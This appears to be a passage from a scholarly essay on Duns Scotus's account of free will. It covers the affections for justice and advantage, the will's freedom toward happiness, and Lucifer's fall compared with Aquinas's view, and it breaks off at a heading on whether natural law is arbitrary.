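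González-Ayesta replies that Scotus has two situations in mind. In the real one, the will is a free power and both affections belong to its free appetite. In the fictional one, a will has only the affection for advantage, which is then the same thing as the natural will. Her argument has strong support, because Scotus most wants to blame people for selfish choices. If the affection for advantage worked like a natural power in real people, whatever they did out of it would be necessary, and nobody would be to blame for those choices. The texts on Williams's list do not refute her view if Scotus is describing intellective appetite taken by itself, as he does when he says what the will would do if it were "merely" that. They do show that he was not careful to say which situation he meant.

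Her reading also bears on an argument about trivial choices, which González Ginocchio and Lecón review. Suppose someone chooses between two flavours of ice cream. Both are advantages, and justice does not seem relevant. Is the choice free? John Boler thinks that the power to act or not act is enough for what he calls metaphysical freedom, and that the will already has this power in pursuing advantage. He points out that adding a second affection would not help without this power, since each affection would compel the will whenever it was the only one active. Sukjae Lee replies that a free choice without moral character would be strange in Scotus, because freedom comes from the ability to rise above advantage.

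Michael Barnwell tries to keep something from each view. He argues that the affection for justice frees the will from having to pursue advantage. If it then compelled the will to pursue justice instead, it would be just another natural appetite. So it must give the will a power to act in opposite ways, which the will can also use when choosing among advantages. The choice of ice cream is therefore free, even if it is not a moral choice. González Ginocchio and Lecón object that Barnwell makes freedom begin in one affection and spread to the other, as if they were two separate powers. They also think that even the choice of ice cream has a moral character because of its place in a person's life, since it may be part of a good afternoon with friends or another instance of giving in to greed.

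They are right about the two powers, but Barnwell's main point does not depend on them. If both affections belong to one free will, as González-Ayesta holds, a person can choose freely between two advantages because the will is free, even if neither is more just than the other. Because Scotus identifies innate justice with freedom, the affection for justice then operates, as the ability to hold back, even in choices where nobody has justice in mind. This is an odd result, but his account of virtue supports it. He argued that the will needs virtue because it is undetermined between acting rightly and acting wrongly, which would be strange if the innate affection were already a steady leaning towards what is right.

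## How the will can decline to follow the intellect

In his account of the two affections, Scotus assumes that the will can hold back from what the intellect presents as best. He argues for this ability elsewhere, mostly without mentioning the affections. In his questions on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, he explains what kind of power could hold back in this way, and near the beginning of the *Ordinatio* he tries to show that the will can do so even when the intellect presents perfect happiness.

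### Natural powers and free powers

Aristotle divided powers into rational and non-rational. Fire has a non-rational power and can only heat. A doctor has a rational power, because he can use the same medical knowledge to cure a patient or make him ill. Elías (2021), in *Reasons for willing*, reads Book IX, question 15, of Scotus's *Questions on the Metaphysics* as a critical assessment of this division.

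Scotus accepted the division but based it on how a power comes to act, not on how many effects it has. The sun both softens wax and hardens clay, but it doesn't choose between them. A natural power must act in one way when the conditions are met and nothing impedes it, while a free power can act, not act or act otherwise in the same conditions. Scotus thought this difference was basic. The only answer to why the will is open to opposites is that it is a will, just as the only answer to why heat heats is that it is heat.

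By this test the intellect is a natural power. A student who understands a proof cannot decide to find it invalid. She can close the book, but she does that with her will. A doctor's knowledge is not a counterexample, because it covers both health and disease and so cannot determine which he will produce. Aristotle had noticed this and said that desire or choice must determine it. Scotus concluded that the intellect is rational only in a qualified sense, in that it shows the alternatives. The will chooses between them, so it is the rational power in the strict sense.

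Scotus called the will rational because it meets Aristotle's criterion for a rational power, which is openness to opposites. He did not mean that the will reasons, since reasoning is the intellect's work.

### Freedom at the moment of choice

Suppose that the woman who found the purse decides at noon to keep it and at five past to return it. Her change of mind does not show that she was free at noon, because a traffic light can also change from red to green in those five minutes even though it could not have been green at noon.

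Scotus therefore required what historians call synchronic contingency, the power to will otherwise at the moment of willing. When the woman decides at noon to keep the purse, she must also have the power, at noon, to decide to return it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the basic difference between Scotus and Aquinas, who seems to have been thinking of options spread over time, where reason presents one thing as good now and may present another later. Part of Hoffmann and Michon's defence of Aquinas also involves options spread over time, because adding a premise to one's reasoning takes time.

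In the *Lectura* (Book I, distinction 39), Scotus imagines a will that exists for a single instant and wills something in that instant. It has no later moment in which to change its mind, so if it wills freely, its freedom must be a power it has in that instant. If it does not will freely, lasting longer would not make it free, because a will that lasts for years is in the same position at each instant.

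Scotus claimed that while the woman wills to keep the purse, she still has the power to will otherwise. This may look like a contradiction, but he agreed that she cannot keep the purse and not keep it at once. He also accepted, in one sense, Aristotle's claim that whatever is, necessarily is when it is. Necessarily, if she is keeping the purse, she is keeping it, but it does not follow that she keeps it necessarily.

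Scotus did not think he could prove to a determined sceptic that anything happens contingently. Adapting a remark of Avicenna's, he said that people who deny this should be tortured until they admit that it is possible for them not to be tortured.

### Does the will have to want happiness?

Happiness is the hardest case for this view. Aquinas held that we do not choose happiness freely, because it lacks nothing, so Scotus needed a different source of freedom. According to *The Assessment of Freedom in Duns Scotus's Thought*, Scotus no longer makes freedom depend on an imperfection in the contingent world or in our knowledge of it. If so, the will should remain free even when its object is perfect.

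In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, Duns Scotus asks whether the will must enjoy the ultimate end once the intellect has apprehended it. Enjoying something, in the sense he takes from Augustine, means loving it for its own sake. He asks the question first about people in this life, who think of the end only vaguely, either as happiness in general or as happiness in God. He also asks it about the blessed in heaven, who see God clearly and whose wills the gift of charity has raised above their natural powers, and about an imaginary person to whom God shows himself without giving that gift.

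Scotus's opponents held that the will must enjoy happiness in general, and must enjoy God when it has charity and the intellect sees him clearly. They did not think it must enjoy God as people vaguely conceive him now, because sinners plainly prefer other things. They gave three reasons for the necessity. The will must assent to the ultimate end, just as the intellect must assent to first principles. The will wants whatever it wants because that thing shares in the goodness of the end. And the will can refuse only what is bad or lacks something, but the ultimate end is not bad and lacks nothing. Aquinas had used the first and third of these arguments. Scotus notes that his opponents disagreed about whether the will tends to the end freely, as Henry of Ghent thought, or by nature. They all accepted the necessity, and most of Scotus's arguments are against it.

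Scotus begins with Augustine's remark that nothing is so much in the will's power as the will itself. The will can stop itself from wanting the end by turning the intellect to something else, because it cannot want what the intellect is not thinking of. Scotus argues that if the will can do this through another power, it can surely do it directly. An opponent could reject this inference, because the fact that a person can stop seeing a wall by shutting her eyes does not show that she can stop seeing it with her eyes open.

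His next argument does not depend on that inference. It runs as follows.

1. Anything that must act when nothing impedes it must also remove any impediment that it can remove.
2. Suppose that the will must will the ultimate end when nothing impedes it.
3. If the intellect is not thinking of the end, this impedes the will, because the will cannot will what is unknown.
4. The will can remove this impediment by keeping the intellect on the end.
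5. So the will must keep the intellect on the end.
6. But it does not. People turn their thoughts from happiness to other things as freely as they turn them from anything else.
7. So the will does not have to will the ultimate end.

Scotus models the general rule about impediments on a heavy body. The same necessity that would make it fall makes it press on whatever holds it up, and it breaks through if it can.

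Scotus compares the will's control over thought to sight, as Alexander Broadie explains in *The Primacy of the Will*, from the Gifford Lectures. A person can attend to something at the edge of her field of vision without moving her eyes, and she then sees it more distinctly. Similarly, any clear thought has fainter ones around it, and a faint thought can grow stronger when the will takes pleasure in it.

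### The opponents' replies

An opponent could say that the necessity is only conditional, because the will must want the end if the intellect presents it. Scotus answers that the heavy body's necessity is conditional too. The body must fall only if nothing holds it up, but it still presses on whatever does.

Or the opponent could say that a will, unlike a stone, is free to want or not want some things. It must want the end, which contains all goodness, but it need not want to think about the end, because thinking about it is only one limited good among others. Scotus replies that if one thing has a necessary connection to another, it has an equally necessary connection to whatever must come between them. Otherwise something necessary would depend on something that might not happen. He records that an opponent might concede that a person can want one thing without wanting what it requires.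 Plenty of people want to be fit and do not want to exercise, but nobody thinks that their desire to be fit compels them.

One could also reply that an absent thought is not properly an impediment, because an impediment overpowers an agent and an absent thought does not overpower the will. Scotus restates the argument without relying on impediments. Anything that must rest in an object when the object is present must also keep that object present if it can. The sense appetite, for example, holds the senses on something delightful for as long as possible. A will that had to rest in happiness would therefore hold on to the thought of happiness.

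The opponent might then reply that the will must act once the intellect has acted, but that nothing obliges the will to get the intellect started. Scotus answers that what makes an action necessary must lie within the agent that chiefly performs it, and the intellect's act lies outside the will. So if the will must act once the intellect has acted, the necessity comes from the will's own inclination, which extends to whatever the will needs in order to act, including the intellect's act.

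Duns Scotus compared possible versions of his premise and preferred a modest one, that a power that must act on the most perfect object, and on nothing else, must go on acting as long as it can. This commits him only to saying that a compelled will would never stop thinking about happiness once it had started. He thought the further conclusion, that such a will would also have to start thinking about happiness, was more awkward for his opponents but followed less clearly.

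The opponents can still say that the will never breaks off thoughts of happiness, and that these thoughts end because sensory images intrude. Augustine had pointed out that people do not control what comes to mind. Scotus appeals to the experience of turning one's thoughts away. He adds that the intellect, left to itself, would stay with the ultimate end, because no object moves it more strongly. The opponents can answer that in this life people know the ultimate end only through a description pieced together from general notions, which is hard to keep in mind.

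The argument therefore rests on experience. Minds wander, but people also choose to think about something else, as the woman does if she stops imagining a better life and starts adding up her debts. An opponent will say that she adds them up for the sake of happiness. But Scotus points out that wanting happiness is compatible with wanting anything else, so a will that had to want happiness would have no need to turn the mind away from it.

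This makes the argument fairly strong against the claim that people must actively want happiness whenever they think of it. It does not count against the weaker claim, which Scotus accepted, that everyone is disposed to want happiness. Augustine had written that everyone in a theatre crowd wants to be happy. Scotus replies that people rushing to a show are not all thinking about happiness, so Augustine must mean that they are disposed to want it if they think of it.

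Scotus also argues from the state of the damned, who know what the ultimate end is. If they had to will it, they would either love God for his own sake, which would be supremely right, or want him as a good for themselves, which they know to be impossible. Another of his arguments is that if the will had to want the end, no habit could incline it to do so more readily, just as nobody can train a stone to fall.

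### What clear knowledge changes

Scotus gave the same answer about those who see God clearly. His example is Saint Paul, who according to the New Testament was caught up into paradise. Scotus argued that if Paul had the same charity before and during this vision, nothing in his will had changed, so it could not have gone from loving God freely to loving him of necessity. The vision only brought God, the object of his love, nearer. A pot grows hotter when it is nearer the fire, but the fire still acts in the same way. Clearer knowledge likewise makes an act of love more intense without making it necessary. The blessed do not stop loving God, but Scotus did not think the nature of the will was the reason.

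Scotus therefore rejects the comparison between ends and first principles. Evidence compels the intellect to assent, but no goodness in an object compels the will, which "freely assents to a greater good as it does to a lesser." He also denies that whatever people want, they want for the sake of the ultimate end. God causes every colour, but a person can see a colour without seeing God. Similarly, she can want something whose goodness comes from God without wanting it because she wants God.

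### Willing, nilling and not willing

The opponents' remaining reason was that the will can refuse only what is bad or deficient. Scotus's reply depends on the distinction between rejecting something and not willing it. In English, "She doesn't want the money" usually means that she rejects it, but it could also be true of someone who has never thought about the money. Latin has separate expressions for accepting something (*velle*, to will), rejecting it (*nolle*, to nill), and making no act of will about it (*non velle*, not to will). The woman wills the money if she decides to keep it and nills it if she decides not to. If she puts the money in her bag and postpones the decision, she does neither.

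Duns Scotus grants that the will perhaps cannot nill (will against) the perfect good, because people nill things for being bad or deficient. But the will can still refrain from willing the perfect good, because it is free to act or not to act, as well as to act in one way or another. Aquinas had allowed that people can avoid wanting happiness by not thinking about it, but Scotus makes the stronger claim that they can think about it and still not want it.

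He then considers how the will could refrain from acting. It cannot suspend all its acts by deciding to, because the decision would itself be an act. But it can suspend its acts about one object, as when a person refuses to take any attitude toward a thing until she sees it more distinctly. In this case she nills a possible act of her own will, not the thing itself.

In distinction 1, Scotus says only that nobody has proved that the will cannot nill happiness, and that he may discuss the question elsewhere. In a passage he crossed out, he considered the answer that nilling the end would be like seeing a sound, which sight cannot do, though this is no defect because sounds are not the kind of thing sight is for. He returned to the question in Book IV, distinction 49, and concluded that the will can neither nill happiness nor will misery, because happiness contains nothing to reject and misery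 contains nothing to accept. The will still does not have to will happiness, because it can also refrain from any act about it.

So a woman who keeps the purse against her better judgement can refrain from willing the better course and will the lesser good of having the money. She need not reject honesty as bad. If she gives up a comfortable life out of guilt, she does so because she sees something good in atoning for what she did, not because she wants misery as such.

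### What the intellect contributes

The intellect still supplies every option the will can take up, and its ranking of them has some influence. Broadie takes the phrase *pondus et inclinatio*, "weight and inclination", from one of Scotus's disputations, where it appears in an argument that the object *compels* the will, as a weight compels whatever does not resist it. Scotus answers that what the object impresses on the will only inclines it. In his Paris lectures he says that the will can avoid inclining towards the final judgement of practical reason, but only with difficulty.

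It is less clear whether the intellect also helps to *cause* the act of will. Alliney's *Quando Duns Scoto ha cambiato idea sulla volontà?* describes the two extreme positions of the time. Godfrey of Fontaines, a theologian in Paris, held that the sensory image of an object causes the act of will, so the will only carries out what the object's goodness has determined. Henry of Ghent held that the will causes its own act, and that the object as the intellect understands it is a necessary condition (*causa sine qua non*) but has no influence on the choice.

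In the *Lectura* (Book II, distinction 25), Scotus rejected both Godfrey's view and Henry's. If Godfrey were right, people would not control their acts of will, and nobody could judge those acts morally. If Henry were right, the will would have everything it needed to act and would always be acting, even without an object. Scotus took a middle position, holding that the will and the known object are partial causes that together make up the total cause of the act. The will is the principal cause because it moves freely and sets the other cause to work. Elsewhere he compares such partial causes to two parents, neither of whom gets the power to have a child from the other.

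In Paris, Scotus criticised Godfrey again but did not mention Henry's view. He concluded that nothing created except the will is the total cause of the act of willing. He now compared thought and choice to the parts of a sunbeam. The sun directly causes the whole beam, but the light cannot reach the far part without first reaching the near part. Likewise, an act of will needs an earlier act of the intellect, but that earlier act does not cause it.

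Historians have disagreed about these texts for almost a century. In 1927 Carl Balić argued that Scotus treated the will as the sole cause in his Paris lectures, then returned to joint causation in a second Oxford commentary. But the supposed second commentary was the *Lectura*, which predates the Paris lectures. The editors of the critical edition corrected this mistake in 1993 but still concluded that Scotus had believed in joint causation throughout. In 2001 Stephen Dumont argued that Scotus did change his mind, but in the opposite direction, from joint causation toward the will as sole cause. Alliney agrees.

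The wording of the Paris conclusion does not settle whether Scotus thought the will was the sole cause. If nothing other than the will is the *total* cause, the intellect could still be a partial one, and François Loiret has argued that Scotus never calls the will the total cause. Dumont has better evidence in Scotus's changed treatment of an argument by Godfrey. Godfrey had objected that a will which moved itself would always be acting, and that if a known object were only a necessary condition, anything that changed could be said to have changed itself. Scotus adopted this argument against Henry in the *Lectura* but attacked it at length in Paris, which he would hardly have done if he still needed it. The sunbeam also suits the view that the will is the sole cause, because the near part of a beam does not cause the far part.

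Dumont attributes the change to Gonsalvus of Spain, Scotus's master in Paris, who held a view like Henry's. Dumont also suggests that Scotus may have come to think only that this view was defensible. Scotus never revised this question for the *Ordinatio*, so no later version settles the matter. On either view, the woman can keep the purse against her judgement. The views differ on whether the thought of the rent helps produce her choice or only has to come before it.

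### Can the will move itself?

Godfrey's objection draws on an Aristotelian principle that nothing changes itself. To heat something, a thing must be hot, and to become hot, it must not be hot yet. Nothing can be both at once, so cold water needs something else to heat it. By the same reasoning, a will that is not yet willing needs something else to move it to act.

Scotus replied in Book IX, question 14, of the *Questions on the Metaphysics* that this holds only where a cause must already have the feature it produces. Many causes do not need to have it already. Medieval physicists thought, for example, that the sun heats things without being hot itself. Likewise, a will can without contradiction have the power to produce a decision that it does not yet have.

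This still leaves the charge that such a will would always be acting. That would be true of a natural power, which acts whenever it has what it needs, but a free power can have everything it needs and not act. Godfrey might complain that Scotus has won by definition, but Godfrey's own argument assumes that every power works as natural powers do, which Scotus denies.

Scotus has a weaker answer to the worry that anything could then be said to change itself. The sunbeam example shows that one effect can depend on another without being caused by it. But it does not show how to recognise such cases, so Godfrey could still ask why we should say that fire causes wood to burn, rather than that fire is only a condition under which wood burns itself.

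### Is a free choice a matter of chance?

Suppose two women with the same history and needs find similar purses, and both judge clearly that they ought to return them, but only one does. Nothing in either woman before the choice explains the difference, so it looks like chance.

In question 15 Scotus replies that a thing can be undetermined in two ways. Clay can become a bowl or a tile because it has neither shape, and it needs a potter to give it one. The potter can make either because she has more than enough skill for both. The will is undetermined as the potter is, through what Scotus calls superabundant sufficiency, so it doesn't need luck or anything else to complete it before it can act.

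This reply shows that the choice has a cause. The woman who keeps the purse does so on purpose and can say why, whereas for Aristotle a chance event is one that nobody intended. But the reply does not explain why she kept the purse rather than returning it, since she had reasons for both. Scotus accepted this consequence and took the same view of God's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that God may have had reasons for what he chose, but that there is no complete explanation apart from God's will, because such an explanation would make the choice necessary.

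A critic who thinks every fact has a complete explanation will object to contingency in general, not just to Scotus's account of the will. More moderate critics, who accept that some facts lack such an explanation, have a better case. They can still ask what makes this choice *up to* the woman if everything she thinks and feels beforehand would have been the same either way. Scotus can reply that the choice is the exercise of her own power, and that people who make a choice experience being able not to make it. This will not satisfy critics who doubt that experience can show that they have this ability.

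Broadie presents the problem as a dilemma. If the will can weigh the intellect's judgement, it seems to be a kind of intellect, and intellects are not free. If it cannot, the judgement should make no difference to it, and choices would be random. He answers with Scotus's formal distinction between the two powers. Free acts are not random because the powers are united, but the intellect does not fully determine those acts because the powers are still distinct. This answer is only partly convincing, because it explains how the person who chooses can be the same person who judged, but not how a judgement can incline her strongly without compelling her.

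### Was Scotus a voluntarist?

Broadie argues that Scotus does not deserve his reputation as an extreme voluntarist. Extreme voluntarism, as Broadie defines it, is the view that the will can ignore reason and acts freely to the extent that it is not responding to reason. Scotus thought that an act of will requires an earlier act of the intellect, and on Broadie's reading the will always, or almost always, acts as the intellect directs. Broadie concludes that one could call Scotus's view "the maximal sort of intellectualism compatible with the doctrine of free will."

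Broadie is right that Scotus never thought the will could ignore the intellect. But by this standard Henry of Ghent was not an extreme voluntarist either, because he too thought that nobody can will what is unknown. Even if people nearly always do what they judge best, it does not follow that their judgement explains their choice. An intellectualist has to deny that they could have chosen otherwise while making the same judgement, and Broadie himself insists that Scotus thought they could.

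Scotus also gave the will primacy in value. Love is an act of the will, and he thought loving God is better than knowing him. One objection was that the will depends on the intellect and so cannot rank above it. Scotus replied that an end depends on the means to it and still ranks above them, as health ranks above the medicine that restores it. Someone could accept this ranking and still be an intellectualist about choice, because the ranking doesn't settle what causes a choice. On that question Scotus was a voluntarist even in the *Lectura*, where he gave the intellect its largest role, because he already held there that the will is the principal cause and moves freely.

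## How an angel could sin with full knowledge

The fall of Lucifer is the hardest test of Scotus's claim that knowledge does not determine choice. An intellectualist can suspect that the woman who kept the purse was distracted by worry about the rent. Lucifer had no body or money worries to distract him, and Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, whose version of the story most later theologians adopted, ranks him as the highest of the angels.

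In that version, as Hoffmann retells it, all the angels stayed good for a short time, when they did not yet see God directly. Then some held to God out of love, while others sinned through pride and envy. Lucifer sinned first, and the other fallen angels consented. Lombard also followed an old reading of a passage in Isaiah, according to which Lucifer wanted to be God's equal.

Hoffmann uses "clear-eyed evildoing" to mean doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and that it will harm oneself. Most of the medieval authors he studies thought this was impossible, because they believed that something goes wrong in a sinner's thinking. Scotus disagreed. According to *The Angelic Will*, a chapter that defends Aquinas against Scotus, he held that the will can sin without any error or lack of consideration in the intellect.

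### Loving someone and wanting something for them

If the woman wants the money in the purse, she wants it for somebody, perhaps herself or her daughter. Scotus distinguished two acts of will. In love of friendship (*velle amicitiae*), a person loves someone for their own sake. In love of desire (*velle concupiscentiae*), a person wants a thing for the sake of someone or something else. The woman loves her daughter with love of friendship and wants the rent money for her with love of desire. "Friendship" is a technical term here, since people can also love themselves in this way.

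Scotus used the distinction to conclude that Lucifer's first sinful act was to love himself too much. The first act could not have been a rejection, because people reject a thing for the sake of something they already want. Nor could it have been a desire for some benefit, because such a desire depends on love for whoever is to have the benefit. That leaves a love of friendship, and its object was not God, since nobody can love God too much for his own sake.

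Scotus thought that Lucifer then wanted happiness, the greatest advantage there is, for the self he loved. Lucifer might have wanted it too strongly, too soon or without earning it. The third and last stage was his rejection of God. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus* describes this stage as a decision to hate God or one's neighbour as a threat to one's unjust desires. So Lucifer came to hate God because God stood between him and something good, and he did not need to want evil as such at any stage.

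The same thesis argues that the two kinds of love explain the first stage better than the two affections do. The affection for advantage inclines Lucifer to want whatever suits him, which explains his desire for happiness. But he has to love himself before he can want anything for himself, and loving someone for their own sake sounds more like the affection for justice. Scotus cannot say that the first sin came from the affection for justice, because he held that no sin does. Perhaps he could say that justice requires Lucifer to love himself as a great but limited good, and that he sinned by going beyond this. That would explain why the self-love was wrong, but not which affection inclined Lucifer to it.

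Scotus asked whether the first sin was pride, and his answer was unusual. Suárez, in *De Angelis, Lib. 7, Cap. 10*, written about three centuries later, reports that Scotus regarded Lucifer's delight in himself as pride only in a general sense, or as a spiritual form of *luxuria*, the sin of lust.

Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, also doubted that an angel could sin by wanting the happiness within its natural powers. Angels had that happiness from the start, so they could not want it too soon or without earning it. He argued that they could not want it too strongly either, because it consists mainly in knowing and loving God, and Scotus himself held that love of God cannot be excessive.

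The first part of this objection fails if Scotus meant the happiness of heaven, which the angels did not yet have. Suárez admits that Scotus may have meant this. The distinction between the two loves answers the second part. A woman may want a friend's company so much that she resents his other friends, without caring too much about *him*. In Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare, Scotus distinguishes love of God apart from any relation to oneself, love of union with God, and love of the satisfaction that union brings. Lucifer began by loving union with God, which is good in itself, and came to love it inordinately as his own advantage.

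### Aquinas and the rule that the angel did not consider

Aquinas agreed that Lucifer wanted something good in the wrong way, but he thought the angel had failed to consider something. His main discussion is in New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, a translation from the *Summa theologiae*. There he compares a created will to a craftsman's hand. A craftsman can engrave badly only because his hand is not itself the standard for engraving. Only God's will is its own standard, so any creature can sin unless grace prevents it.

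Aquinas then distinguishes two ways of sinning. The first is to choose something bad, as an adulterer does. He knows that adultery is wrong, and can choose it only because passion or habit makes this act seem good to him now. Lucifer had no passions or bad habits, so he could not have sinned like this. The second is to choose something good without regard to the rule that governs it, as when someone prays but ignores the Church's order of prayer. This kind of sin requires no ignorance, "but merely absence of consideration of the things which ought to be considered." Lucifer sinned in this second way, by seeking happiness through his own natural power instead of from God's grace. Envy followed, because he wanted to be uniquely excellent and saw the good of others as an obstacle.

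Aquinas held a view of this kind early in his career. In *On Fallen Angels*, a selection from his commentary on the *Sentences*, he explains that an option can be worth choosing in one respect but not when all the relevant conditions are considered, and that an angel can go wrong by choosing it because of that one respect. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* dates the commentary to about 1254–1256, roughly fifteen years before his last treatment of the subject.

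Why did Lucifer not consider the rule, when nothing distracted him? Aquinas answers, in a discussion of the cause of evil, with the example of a carpenter who cuts without his ruler. The carpenter does nothing wrong by not holding a ruler until he starts to cut. Aquinas says we need not look for a further cause of the carpenter's not using it, because the freedom of the will is enough. So at this point Aquinas's explanation also ends with the will. Hoffmann finds that all the authors he studies accept, at least implicitly, that a free choice can't be completely explained by what the person was thinking.

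Aquinas's account better explains how the choice could have made sense to Lucifer. On that account, Lucifer was thinking about a real good and not about the reason against pursuing it in that way. Scotus can identify the good that attracted Lucifer, but he cannot explain why Lucifer gave in to the attraction when he also saw why he should hold back.

Scotus gives the better account of blame. If Lucifer simply overlooked the rule, he was careless, like the carpenter, and carelessness seems a small fault for the worst sin in creation. If he deliberately ignored it, he must have had it in mind when he decided to, and that decision is the sin with full knowledge that Aquinas wanted to avoid. Aquinas can reasonably reply that going ahead without the rule is itself voluntary, but this does not explain Lucifer's defiance in the story.

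The two accounts also differ on why the fallen angels never repent. *The Angelic Will* explains that, for Aquinas, an angel sees everything relevant to its choice at once, so it can never discover a reason to change its mind. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Lucifer did not consider the rule. A follower of Aquinas could reply that Lucifer knew the rule and the consequences but did not use the rule to guide his choice. That reply brings Aquinas's account much closer to Scotus's.

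Scotus thought that the fallen angels committed several mortal sins and could have repented after each one. They became fixed in evil because God had decreed that, after a certain number of sins, he would no longer give them the grace to repent. This fits Scotus's account of Lucifer's fall as a series of acts, but it makes the angels' permanent refusal to repent depend on God's decision. Aquinas instead attributes it to how angels think and choose.

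### Could Lucifer want to be God's equal?

A being with a superior intellect would know that no creature can equal God. If Lucifer wanted to equal God anyway, either he was confused or the will can want what the intellect knows to be impossible.

Aquinas denied that Lucifer wanted equality with God in the full sense. In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Malo*, he argues that an angel naturally understands that it receives its existence from something higher, and that nobody pursues what they regard as impossible. He adds that Lucifer wanted a good for himself, and nobody can want for himself a good he would not survive to enjoy. A creature raised to God's level would no longer be the same creature, just as a horse that became a man would no longer be a horse.

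Lucifer could still want to resemble God in some way. Aquinas thought he wanted to reach perfect happiness by his own power, which only God can do. *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of Aquinas's *Summa contra gentiles*, adds that he wanted to rule others and not have his will ruled by any superior.

Aquinas considered the objection that people sometimes want the impossible. He replied that this is only a wish, an incomplete act in which someone would want a thing if it were possible. He did not think anyone could sin by such an act.

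Scotus, by contrast, held that Lucifer could will equality with God. He distinguished an effective volition, which leads someone to look for means, from a simple volition, in which the will takes pleasure in an object whether or not it is attainable. Lucifer could not effectively will to be God's equal, because he knew there were no means to it. But he could have a simple volition for it, and Scotus thought this was enough for sin.

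Scotus and Aquinas disagree about whether a wish can be a sin. Suppose a man wishes that his brother had never been born. He knows that nobody can change the past, and he has no plan to harm his brother. He may not be at fault for merely having the thought, but he does seem to be at fault if he welcomes it and dwells on it with pleasure. Scotus's view fits this case better than Aquinas's.

It also means that Lucifer could want equality with God without making any mistake. He could understand exactly why he would never be as happy as God and still want to be. God could not have prevented this by giving him more, because no gift could make a creature God's equal. For Anselm and Aquinas, by contrast, Lucifer wanted a happiness he would have received if he had stayed loyal.

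### Does a preference need a judgement that something is better?

Thomists have a general argument against this account. Both sides agree that nobody can will a thing without first seeing it as good. *The Angelic Will* infers that nobody can *prefer* a thing here and now without first seeing it as better here and now. If Lucifer preferred his own unrestrained happiness, he must have judged it the better option at that moment. Otherwise his choice would have been a blind impulse, and therefore not free.

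Scotus accepted the starting point but not the inference. Lucifer's intellect had to present happiness as good, but it did not have to judge that wanting happiness without restraint was better than wanting it as he should, because the will does not always follow the final practical judgement. Lucifer understood both options and what was good about each, so his choice was not blind. According to the chapter, those who take this side never explain how a free choice can arise without direction from the intellect. But for Scotus the intellect does give direction, and the will need not follow it.

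The Thomist position has a difficulty of its own. According to the chapter, an angel's choice always follows its last practical judgement, but the will makes a judgement the last one by accepting it. Suppose Lucifer can judge either that he should hold back or that he should not, and his will accepts the second judgement. If he first judged that it was better to accept that one, we must ask whether yet another judgement led his will to accept the earlier one. If he did not, his will settled the matter without such a judgement, which is close to what Scotus says.

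A Thomist can answer that accepting the judgement and making the choice are a single act, which avoids the regress because there is no earlier preference to explain. But if a judgement counts as the last only because the will chose in accordance with it, the fact that choices always match last judgements no longer shows that judgement determines choice. The Thomist can still fairly object that Scotus doesn't fully explain why Lucifer chose as he did, and Scotus accepted that no free choice can be fully explained.

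### Lucifer and the hypothetical angel

The hypothetical angel, which has no affection for justice, would automatically have the same desire that is sinful in Lucifer. Both want their own happiness as strongly as they can, and neither has to be mistaken about anything. The hypothetical angel does no wrong because it cannot restrain the desire. Lucifer is to blame because his affection for justice enabled him to want happiness less strongly, wait for it, or accept that he had to earn it, and he did none of these.

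The hypothetical angel might even behave better than Lucifer. Suppose both angels know that the only way to enjoy happiness forever is to wait until God gives it. The hypothetical angel would have to wait, since waiting is most to its advantage, and it would deserve no credit for its patience. Lucifer could choose to wait because it was right. But since his will does not have to follow his intellect, he could also rebel while understanding that rebellion was both wrong and bad for him.

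## Whether love of justice is separate from the pursuit of happiness

Lucifer could have moderated his desire for happiness because it was right to do so. He would then have cared about something besides his own advantage, but Scotus's readers disagree about what. A eudaimonist may doubt that it lies outside happiness. On this view, a just angel wants its own happiness as much as any other angel does, but better understands what that happiness includes.

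### What the affection for justice aims at

Allan Wolter and Mary Beth Ingham think that the affection for justice inclines the will to love each thing according to its intrinsic worth, which the intellect can recognise. A person or an honest act is good whether or not anybody else gains from it. God deserves the most love because nothing is better than God.

Thomas Williams thinks that the affection for justice is the will's capacity to follow a moral law, most of which depends on God's free choice. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Scotus, he argues that by the time of the Paris lectures, Scotus used "affection for justice" only as a name for the will as free. If so, the affection is an ability with no object of its own, and a just person's aim has to come from the law she follows.

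Suppose the woman returns the purse because it is the right thing to do. For Wolter and Ingham, she is responding to the goodness of the owner and of his having what belongs to him. For Williams, she is following a moral law against stealing, and God could have made a different law. Neither side thinks she has to be pursuing her own happiness.

Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, finds that interpreters who contrast the affection for justice with self-interest also disagree among themselves. Some describe this affection as an inclination to love things because they are good in themselves, and others as an inclination to love other beings for their own sake. The difference matters if the owner of the purse is unpleasant, because the woman might care about honesty without caring much about him.

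### Two grades of natural law

Theologians commonly regarded the Ten Commandments as natural law, the basic moral law that holds for everyone. In *Ordinatio* III, distinction 37, Scotus divided natural law into two grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that natural law in the strict sense consists of propositions that are true because of what their terms mean, and whatever follows from them. One example is that God is not to be hated. God is by definition the being most worthy of love, so this is necessarily true, and even God could not make it false.

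Only the prohibitions against hating God, worshipping anything else and treating God with irreverence belong to natural law in this strict sense. By tradition, the first three commandments deal with God and the other seven with other people, but even the third, which requires people to keep the Sabbath, does not belong. It is not self-evident that people should worship God on Saturday, and Scotus thought it was no longer true, since Christians worship on Sunday. He also did not think it self-evident that people should worship God at some time or other.

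Natural law in the looser sense includes the commandments about other people, such as those on honouring one's parents and not stealing. Scotus calls them "highly consonant" with the strict natural law, but they are not self-evident and do not follow from it. They are contingent, so their truth depends on God's will. In Williams's example, people are obliged to honour their parents but not their cousins. God could have imposed both obligations or neither, just as he could have created unicorns and no elephants.

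Williams gives a stranger example in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Augustine, Anselm and Duns Scotus Revisited*. If God had made it true that people ought always to walk round trees counterclockwise, they would be obliged to, even though walking that way has no value. Williams calls the view "pretty bonkers" but thinks Scotus was comfortable with it.

It follows that no intellect, however powerful, could deduce the commandments about other people from the natures of things. Truths about human nature are necessary, and Scotus thought that a contingent proposition can never follow from a necessary one. An angel that understood human nature perfectly could see that people need food and shelter, and that a thief may deprive them of both, but it could not deduce from this that theft is forbidden. It would also need to know what God had willed, and God could have willed otherwise.

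### Is the law arbitrary?

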